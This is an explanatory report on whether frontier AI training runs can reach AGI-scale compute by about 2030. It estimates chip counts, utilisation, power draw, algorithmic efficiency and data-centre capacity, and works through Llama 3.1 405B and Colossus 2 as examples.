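# Can frontier training runs reach AGI-scale compute? Chips, power, algorithmic efficiency and concentration

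## Training compute and the factors that set it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Writers shorten large counts with notation such as 4e25, which means 4 followed by 25 zeros.

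A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, computers pass text through the model in small pieces (tokens), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and to do better at particular tasks such as coding. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), puts a recent frontier run, one of the largest of its time, at around 1e26 floating-point operations (FLOP). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take about 400 million years. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research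 group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Forecasters track training compute because capability has tended to rise with it. As compute increases, a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) fitted such curves to small models trained on budgets between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP, then extrapolated to a run almost four thousand times larger than the biggest of these. The extrapolation suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, and the team settled on 405 billion. Scaling laws usually predict only the error in predicting text, so the team fitted a second curve to relate that error to benchmark scores. The resulting forecast for one benchmark was only slightly too low.

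Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Whether training runs can reach the compute needed for AGI depends on how much compute is available and how much AGI requires. The supply is partly measurable from chip sales, power contracts, satellite images of data centres and the occasional technical paper that discloses details. Nobody has observed how much AGI requires, and the estimates rest on indirect arguments and vary widely.

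### What a FLOP figure covers

The training compute quoted for a model normally covers only the final run. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models, and for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. Ostrovsky reports that the final run took less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that wants to train a 1e26 FLOP model therefore has to pay for much more than 1e26 FLOP.

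Estimates of training compute depend partly on counting conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP and puts fine-tuning in a separate column from the main total. The database does not adjust for numerical precision, although chips run faster at lower precision. NVIDIA lists its H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. A developer who moves to 8 bits can thus double the peak FLOP available from the same chips in the same time, though each 8-bit operation may not be as useful as a 16-bit one.

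Post-training is a bigger gap in the public data. Meta's published compute total for its largest Llama 3 model covers only pre-training, which was a reasonable approximation of total training compute in 2024. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training that teaches models to reason at length. In a 2026 newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

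### The four factors

For any run, training compute is the product of four things:

C = N × P × U × T

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient though now historical example because Meta published nearly all the numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, the model ranked second of 67 tracked models on Epoch's capability index at release and has since dropped to 169th of 248.

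| Symbol | Meaning | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of chips | about 16,000 H100s |
| P | peak speed of one chip | about 1e15 FLOP/s |
| U | utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved | to be worked out |
| T | duration in seconds | 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds |
| C | training compute | about 4e25 FLOP |

The chip count, duration and total are from Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training could keep growing to 2030. At full speed for the whole 72 days, the chips would have performed 16,000 × 1e15 × 6.2 million, or about 1e26 operations. They performed 4e25, so utilisation was about 40%.

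Meta's own measurements agree, with the Llama Team reporting utilization between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of the run. The total can also be calculated without knowing anything about the hardware. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Multiplying these six operations by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8e25, the same total Meta reports.

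A third check agrees slightly less well. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. On 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once, that is 78 days rather than 72, and it implies a utilisation of about 35%. Stoppages probably explain much of the difference. All the chips in such a run work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, but still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

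A gap between 35% and 40% is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of training compute. Most leading developers publish much less than Meta did, so outsiders must guess the chip count or the training duration. Epoch AI gives its "confident" estimates a margin of a factor of 3 either way, its "likely" ones a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones, such as that for OpenAI's 2023 flagship GPT-4, a factor of about 31.

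More than half of the chips' capacity goes unused, mostly because they are waiting. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists the usual causes as memory that cannot deliver numbers as fast as the processor can use them, delays as data crosses the network between chips, and work that does not divide evenly among them. Large distributed runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation. Utilisation has two easily confused definitions. Hardware utilisation includes operations that chips repeat because storing the earlier results would have taken too much memory, while model utilisation includes only the operations the model strictly requires. For PaLM, a 2022 Google model, hardware utilisation was 57.8% and model utilisation 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure. The Llama figures are model utilisation, and so is U here, because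 the six-operations rule also leaves out repeated work.

The identity also accounts for growth in training compute over time. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for large training runs since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. Among models with data on all three factors, the product of the three grew about 4.3-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth in training compute itself. The separate rates multiply to only about 3.6 because each comes from a somewhat different set of models. Utilisation contributed little, perhaps 1.1-fold a year, based on 22 models.

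### One run's share of the world's chips

N is the world's stock of AI chips multiplied by concentration, which here means the share of that stock used in a single run. Because chips differ in speed, the stock is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

Epoch AI estimates that the world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. Meta's 16,000 chips were between about 0.5% and 1% of that stock. The same study estimated that the best-supplied company could in principle use about 26% of the stock for one run, with a range of 16% to 40%. Increasing the share from Meta's level to 26% would raise N, and therefore C, by a factor of at least 20 without anyone making more chips. However, the company would have to use most of its chips, wherever they were, to train one model, which would be difficult to organise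 in practice.

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. That matches the low estimate for the entire world less than three years earlier. A 72-day training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.7e27 FLOP, more than 90 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

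### Power counts the same chips again

Training compute is also a quantity of energy multiplied by the efficiency with which the hardware turns energy into arithmetic:

C = W × e × T

Here W is power in watts and e is FLOP per joule, where a joule is one watt for one second. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI started from the H100's rated 700 watts, roughly doubled it for the rest of the server and the network, and added a fifth for cooling and power distribution. That came to about 1,700 watts per chip and 27 megawatts for the cluster. At 27 megawatts, the cluster would use about 1.7e14 joules over 72 days. Dividing the run's 4e25 FLOP by that energy gives roughly 2.4e11 FLOP per joule.

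This calculation restates the chip-count calculation in other units, so it adds no new information about the run. If w is the watts per chip, including overheads, then W = N × w and e = P × U / w. The w cancels in W × e × T, which leaves N × P × U × T as before. With P = 1e15, U = 0.4 and w = 1,700, e is again about 2.4e11.

The efficiency figure depends on the assumed overheads. A later Epoch AI dataset lists the same run at 22 megawatts because the group now assumes lower server and cooling overheads, which raises the estimated efficiency to about 2.8e11 FLOP per joule. Both power figures are calculated peaks. The cluster likely drew less on average, in which case the true efficiency was higher still.

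Chips and power therefore each limit the size of a training run, and the tighter limit determines how large it can be. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s but has a grid connection of only 85 megawatts. At 1,700 watts per chip, it can run 50,000 of them. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation then yields about 1.7e26 FLOP, and the other 50,000 chips add nothing until more power arrives. More power would likewise not help a company that had only 50,000 chips. Doubling both chips and power doubles training compute; a forecast that it would quadruple counts the same expansion twice. Epoch AI's 2024 study avoids this error by estimating the largest run each constraint would permit by itself and then identifying the tightest constraint. The historical record is consistent with this relationship, since the Epoch AI dataset shows that the power used by frontier runs has grown mainly because developers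 use more chips, while power per chip has risen only a few percent a year.

### Effective compute

Raw FLOP leave out improvements in method. If researchers find a way to reach a given level of performance with a tenth of the computation, each operation does the work of ten. Effective compute puts this into the sum:

E = A × C

A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen since a reference year. If A is 10, a run of 4e25 FLOP performs as well as a run of 4e26 FLOP would have in the reference year. A includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for the larger part. Most estimates put A's growth at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

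Estimates of how many FLOP AGI would take usually assume the methods of a particular year. The right comparison is with the effective compute of a future run, measured from that same year. Using the run's raw compute instead would make AGI look further off than the estimate implies.

### Whether the factors are separate

The equation C = N × P × U × T always holds for a finished run, because utilisation (U) is calculated as whatever value makes the two sides equal. Forecasting is riskier because it usually means extending a trend for each factor and multiplying the results, which assumes that the factors are independent. There is some evidence that they aren't. When the Llama Team doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell slightly, from 43% to 41%, because the same batch of text had to be split among twice as many groups of chips. Rising chip speed also tends to lower utilisation,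 because memory has improved more slowly than processors.

The length of a training run depends on how quickly developers expect chips to improve. When chips improve slowly, developers gain less by waiting for new ones and have more reason to let a run continue. Epoch AI's projections therefore assume a correlation of −0.7 between the length of runs and the rate of improvement in chips. They also assume a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data centre power, on the reasoning that companies investing heavily in chips will also invest in electricity. These correlations are Epoch AI's judgements, not measurements, but setting them all to zero would be a less plausible judgement.

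The multiplication is the least secure part of E = A × C because it assumes that the efficiency gain, A, is the same for small and large runs. Epoch AI thinks it likely that at least some new methods save proportionally more in larger runs. If so, A depends partly on C, and slower growth in training compute would also slow the measured gains in efficiency.

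## Chips: how many are made and how fast they are

Epoch AI used its growth rates for the number of chips, run length and chip speed to calculate what share of the growth in training compute came from each. Growth rates multiply, so Epoch compared their logarithms, which add. It also resampled its list of models 500 times to get a range for each rate.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the total |
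|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The order of the first two is uncertain because their ranges overlap. When Epoch narrowed the sample from the top ten models to the top five, the share due to more chips rose to 48%. Starting the trend in 2017 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Utilisation would account for about 7% of growth (90% interval 0% to 12%), but Epoch had too few figures to include it. Utilisation also has limited room to grow, because a run at 40% of peak speed could gain at most a factor of 2.5 in total.

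Runs cannot keep getting longer for many years either, and Epoch doubts that any will exceed a year. More chips and faster chips together increase compute about 2.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using different data, found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. That dataset covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, but only the largest machines matter for frontier training.

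### Speed and price per chip

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to the H100's. The ratings and prices below come from Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents | Price | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
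| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |

The Google and Amazon chips look very cheap partly because the prices measure different things. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the table lists what it pays suppliers such as Broadcom. None of the prices includes servers, networking or buildings. Performance per dollar rose 1.7-fold from Nvidia's H100 to its B200, which reached customers a little over two years later, so the gain was roughly 1.3-fold a year.

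Chips have become faster partly by using fewer bits for each number. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits made chips about 10 times faster. Moving to 8 bits then doubled peak speed. In 2024 Epoch AI expected training to switch to 8 bits by 2030 and included that doubling in its projection. Epoch now believes major labs already use 8-bit formats widely for training. A forecast that starts from 8-bit capacity in 2026 and then multiplies by 2 for the switch would count that gain twice.

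Nvidia's newest chips are faster still at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion operations a second for the B200 and 13,500 trillion for the B300. How much this extra speed helps training depends on whether models still learn well when they compute with such coarse numbers. These gains are also limited, since a 4-bit number can be halved in size only twice more, to 1 bit.

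The next generation, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, has just begun to ship. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports gains of up to 2 times on MLPerf Training, an industry test that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. This is Nvidia's best case, but it is based on completed training rather than the peak speed given in a specification sheet.

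### Supply in late 2026

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google together rise from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling its Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

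An earlier Epoch figure, growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), seems to conflict with this. Epoch described it as growth in total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which Juniewicz and You also measured. The main difference is that the older trend begins in 2022, and so includes the sixfold surge, while the newer one begins after the surge.

After a surge in sales, the total stock of chips grows at a different rate from sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, when new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. The rates differed because most of the stock at the end of 2024 had been added that year, about 5.3 million of 6.9 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's sales estimates.

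| Year | New capacity (H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end | Growth in new capacity | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | | |
| 2025 | 14 million | 21 million | 2.7× | 3.1× |
| 2026, if the trend held | 36 million | 57 million | 2.5× | 2.7× |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate. Extending the 3.3-fold trend from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 would give about three times as much capacity as assuming 2.5-fold annual growth over the same period.

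The 2026 row is an extrapolation. The last world total Epoch AI stated, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was "more than 15 million" H100-equivalents, from data that ran only partway through the last quarter of 2025. A separate Epoch AI piece supports the figure of 21 million for the end of 2025. *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which are versions of the B200 and B300, and puts them at roughly 40% of world supply. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that implies a total of about 21 million.

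These totals count chips delivered, including some not yet installed, and Epoch does not subtract retired ones. Its 90% intervals for individual chips mostly span a factor of about 2. The totals exclude smaller chip designers.

Performance per dollar has risen 1.3-fold a year, while capacity has risen 2.5-fold. Spending on chips has therefore had to roughly double every year, so growth in capacity depends on capital spending as much as on engineering.

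Nvidia's share of new computing power has barely changed. Epoch estimates that it was about 62% in the first quarter of 2024 and 61% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, Google's share rose from 13% to 20% and Amazon's fell from 14% to 10%, though the Amazon figures are the least reliable because Epoch has little direct evidence on Trainium sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, name Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs as one contributor to the recent growth in world supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts those shipments at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, double the computing power of the quarter before. If total sales stayed on trend, these chips made up about a fifth of new capacity, so Google has probably held its larger share without adding much to it.

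### Packaging, memory and wafers

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and three stages of production can limit how fast supply grows.

The first is manufacturing the processors. A chip factory, usually one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. AI chips need leading-edge wafers, which have the smallest and most efficient circuits. Increasing the supply requires building new factories, which takes years, or outbidding the makers of phones and other computers for existing capacity.

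Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, so data can move between them quickly. Packaging lines are simpler than wafer factories, and manufacturers can add them faster.

The memory is a special kind called high-bandwidth memory, built from stacks of memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. To make more, they can build new production lines or convert lines that make ordinary memory, which leaves less memory for phones and computers.

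In 2024 Epoch named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the current constraints. Packaging looks easier to relieve, because better processors do not reduce the need for memory. A B300 has 268 gigabytes of usable memory and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it has about 106 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 on an H100. On these figures, memory production has to grow at least as fast as computing power.

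A faster chip often uses more of the silicon, packaging and memory that limit how many chips can be made, so forecasting total computing power is safer than extending the trends in chip numbers and speed separately. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 1.03 million a year later, yet the computing power it sold rose 2.9-fold. Counted in chips, all the growth came from speed. But the B200 and B300 each contain two large processor dies (pieces of silicon), while the H100 has one. Counted in dies, Nvidia's output rose about 1.8-fold and the speed of each die about 1.6-fold. The historical split between more chips and faster chips therefore depends partly on what counts as one chip.

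### The 2030 estimate against what exists

Epoch's 2024 study estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply enough chips for one developer to use 100 million H100-equivalents in a training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate corresponds to a run of 9e29 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 100 million H100s would complete that run in about 130 days, within the two to nine months the study assumed.

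The 100 million chips are only one developer's share, so the world stock must be much larger. If the best-supplied company can put 26% of the stock into one run, as the study estimated, the world needs about 385 million H100-equivalents. It had about 21 million at the end of 2025. To reach 385 million by the end of 2029, the stock would have to roughly double every year, which is slower than it has been growing. The low end of Epoch's range requires about 77 million, which the stock would reach in the first half of 2027 on its present trend. The high end requires about 1.5 billion, so the stock would have to nearly triple every year to reach it by the same date.

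On this evidence, the central estimate looks attainable and perhaps a little cautious. But in the last year of that doubling, the industry would have to add about 190 million H100-equivalents, more than 13 times what it added in 2025. If chip speed kept growing 1.41-fold a year, this would take a bit over three times as many chips as in 2025. Production of high-bandwidth memory would still have to grow about 13-fold, unless designers found ways to use less of it per operation. Supply has grown faster than required so far, but one or two years of fast growth are weak evidence that memory makers can sustain it for four.

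### What H100-equivalents leave out

The H100-equivalent measures only peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100, although SemiAnalysis lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can read from memory) of 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. The B300 has the same rating as the B200, but for $6,000 more it provides about 50% more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

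Epoch found that memory bandwidth historically doubled about every 4.1 years and computing speed about every 2.3 years. In the latest generation, from the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew almost as much as computing speed, rising 2.4-fold while 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold.

Software also widens the gap between peak and achieved speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* says that a model designed for Nvidia's H100 generation may not make full use of the B200 generation or of another company's chips. Google has an interest in making this point because it sells a rival chip, but the point is still a reason to expect utilisation to dip whenever developers change hardware.

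Inference shows how much the unit leaves out. To produce each new token, the processors must read the model's parameters from memory, and they often sit idle while they wait. Serving many requests at once produces more tokens per read, but each request needs its own memory for the text so far. Large models also need several chips, which must constantly exchange results. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

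Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Networking explains some of the difference. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server that links eight, although the silicon is the same. The eight-chip server's B300 still has about 13 times the capacity of the H100. Neither memory size nor bandwidth has grown nearly that much, so the rest probably comes from their combined effect, since more memory lets a chip serve more requests each time it reads the parameters. The estimates come from a model of one type of work, and other workloads would give other ratios.

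Across all the chips in use, the gap is smaller but still substantial. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The H100-equivalent is a reasonable guide to pre-training capacity. In pre-training, a chip processes many tokens together and uses each number it reads from memory many times, so arithmetic speed matters more. The results above therefore do not mean that training capacity grew 4.6-fold. Nvidia's results for Vera Rubin fit this, with a gain of up to 2 times in training but more than 10 times in agent work per watt. Post-training that teaches a model to reason by reinforcement learning also involves inference, because the model generates many attempted answers and then learns from their scores. As more of a run's compute goes into this kind of training, a count of H100-equivalents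 will increasingly understate what new chips add.

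## Electricity: what a run draws and what sites can supply

The stock of chips limits the size of a training run, and so does the electricity available to run them. Rearranging C = W × e × T turns FLOP into watts:

W = C / (e × T)

A run needs more power if it contains more FLOP, and less if the hardware does more FLOP per joule (e) or the developer spreads the work over a longer time (T).

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) use about 40% of a site's power. The rest runs the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI therefore estimates a site's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5. For a 700-watt H100, that gives 1,750 watts, close to the 1,700 watts per chip used in the 27-megawatt estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

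Published power figures for data centres refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power covers only the servers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, provides a check on the conversion. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that training Grok 3 took about 4e26 FLOP. That is ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, on the same type of chip, over perhaps 120 days instead of 72. Ten times the compute in 1.67 times the time takes six times the power, or about 160 megawatts, which is close to the data centre's peak capacity of around 150 megawatts.

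### Six gigawatts for a run in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study applied the same method to a run of 2e29 FLOP, the size runs would reach in 2030 if training compute grew about 4-fold a year.

| Input | Assumption | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 5,000 times Llama 3.1 405B | × 5,000 |
| More efficient chips | 1.28-fold a year | ÷ 4 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | twice the FLOP per joule | ÷ 2 |
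| Longer runs | 1.2-fold a year | ÷ 3 |

The three savings multiply to 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and multiplying that by 27 megawatts gives 5.6 gigawatts (GW), which Epoch rounded to 6. All US data centres together used about 20 GW on average when Epoch made the estimate.

The chip efficiency assumption has held up well. SpaceX disclosed that the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the cluster needs 239 megawatts of IT power. That is about 860 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1,400 for an actual H100. Efficiency therefore improved 1.6-fold between two generations that began shipping two years apart, or just under 28% a year. EPRI gets 27% a year from the chips' specifications. It also cites a faster trend of 40% a year, but from only nine widely used chips. At 40%,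 the 2030 run would need about 3 GW.

Progress between generations is uneven, however. The second cluster at Colossus 2 has as many processors as the first. They are newer GB300s, but their 8-bit speed is the same, and the cluster's servers draw 220 megawatts, compared with 210 for the first. The next generation, Rubin, may not save much electricity either. S&P Global reports that a Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as its predecessor. Nvidia claims that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a quarter as many chips. That would halve the electricity needed. But if the gain of up to 2 times on MLPerf Training is per chip, Rubin would save almost no electricity per FLOP.

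The halving for 8-bit numbers is still right in a comparison with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 16 bits. Most of that saving has probably already happened, so it will not slow growth in power use again between 2026 and 2030. EPRI also doubts that developers get the full factor of 2, because lower precision can hurt training or reduce utilisation.

Run length is the weakest input. Tripling 72 days gives 216, and EPRI's assumptions give about 200 days by 2030. EPRI also cites an estimate that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish on the same day. Competition may keep runs much shorter, since leading companies now release models every few months. If runs stay at 100 days, the same 2e29 FLOP would need about 12 GW.

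The run could also be larger than this by 2030. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 by Epoch's latest count, and at that rate developers would reach 2e29 FLOP in late 2029. They would need about 8 GW, because they would have less efficient chips and less time per run than the 2030 estimate assumes. Six gigawatts is therefore a reasonable middle figure for a run of 2e29 FLOP, though anything from 3 to 12 GW is quite possible.

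### The later forecast: 4 to 16 GW

The white paper by Epoch and EPRI, published in August 2025, forecasts growth rates and doesn't start from a target size:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It also assumes that efficiency grows by 33% to 52% a year and run length by 10% to 20%. The lower efficiency figure averages the 26% and 40% trends in chip efficiency, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from the switch to 8 bits. The forecasters combined these ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each. In the central result, power grows 2.6-fold a year, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2.2 to 2.9.

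Growth at this rate would raise power draw from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The historical rate was 2.2-fold, at the bottom of the forecast range. The forecast is higher mainly because the forecasters expect training runs to lengthen more slowly than they have so far, so developers will need bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the same pace.

That step assumes that compute growth stays fixed when run length changes, and EPRI says it may not. Developers who can't lengthen their runs might build larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. A jump in chip efficiency could lead to larger runs instead of lower power demand, especially if electricity limits their size. The three rates are therefore not independent. The top of the range requires fast compute growth together with slow growth in run length and chip efficiency, which is less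 likely than simple sampling implies. The forecast describes what developers would want if their trends continued, and Epoch AI notes that it doesn't model supply limits in detail.

A projection based on the power draw of whole clusters falls in the same range. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the highest power draw of any single machine rose from 13 megawatts in January 2019 to 280 megawatts in 2025, doubling about every 13 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates this growth to 9 gigawatts in 2030. This projection starts higher than EPRI's, because a company's whole cluster may be larger than any run it has completed, but it grows more slowly.

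### The largest sites

These figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres as of late November 2026. Epoch AI builds the database from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
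| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

New Carlisle is second in power but third in computing capacity, because Amazon's own Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest. The figures are estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For most sites Epoch also estimates chip counts from power, so the last column partly reflects its assumptions about efficiency. Colossus 2 is the best check on these estimates because the company disclosed chip counts for much of the site.

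SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of IT power by October 2025, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June, less than 16 months after clearing began.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3-fold a year. The trend rests on only ten records. When Epoch randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The November figure for Colossus 2, nearly 15 times the 100,000 H100s that Colossus 1 had in September 2024, fits the trend well.

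The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 leaves growth of about 1.4-fold a year from better chips, in line with the faster of EPRI's two efficiency trends.

The 6 GW estimate is for facility power, so the sites' IT power has to be converted before the two can be compared. At Epoch's default ratio of 1.4 for operators other than the big cloud companies, Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW, a little under a third of what the 2030 run would require. The largest site Epoch expects to be finished by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.263 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW in all. To supply the whole run, a single site would then have to double once more by the end of 2030. That is slower than the recent trend, but nobody has built a site that large. Developers could also spread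 one run over several sites.

A record site's capacity is an upper limit on what one location could contribute to a run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and the data don't show that anyone has used the whole site for one run.

### What holds up supply

A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but it may be finished long before it can deliver power to a distant data centre. In the US, the grid operator must first study a new plant's effects and approve its connection. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the average wait at five years. New transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the users, took up to two years to arrive.

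*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues for fixing the grid connection queue for everyone instead of restricting data centres. One of its recommendations is that the federal energy regulator let grid operators recover costs only in line with measurable cuts in study times. This could shorten the studies, but it would not add transformers or power lines.

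Larger sites are harder to find. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that locations for 1 GW data centres existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. Announced capacity also greatly overstates future supply. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that companies will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW and that half of those built will reach their planned power, so about 25% of the planned capacity will be in active use.

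Gas turbines are also in short supply, and prices suggest that the shortage has worsened. Epoch's 2024 study assumed that a complete gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group that campaigns on data-centre pollution, quotes a report that Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. The second figure is more than twice the first, though the two may not cover the same equipment.

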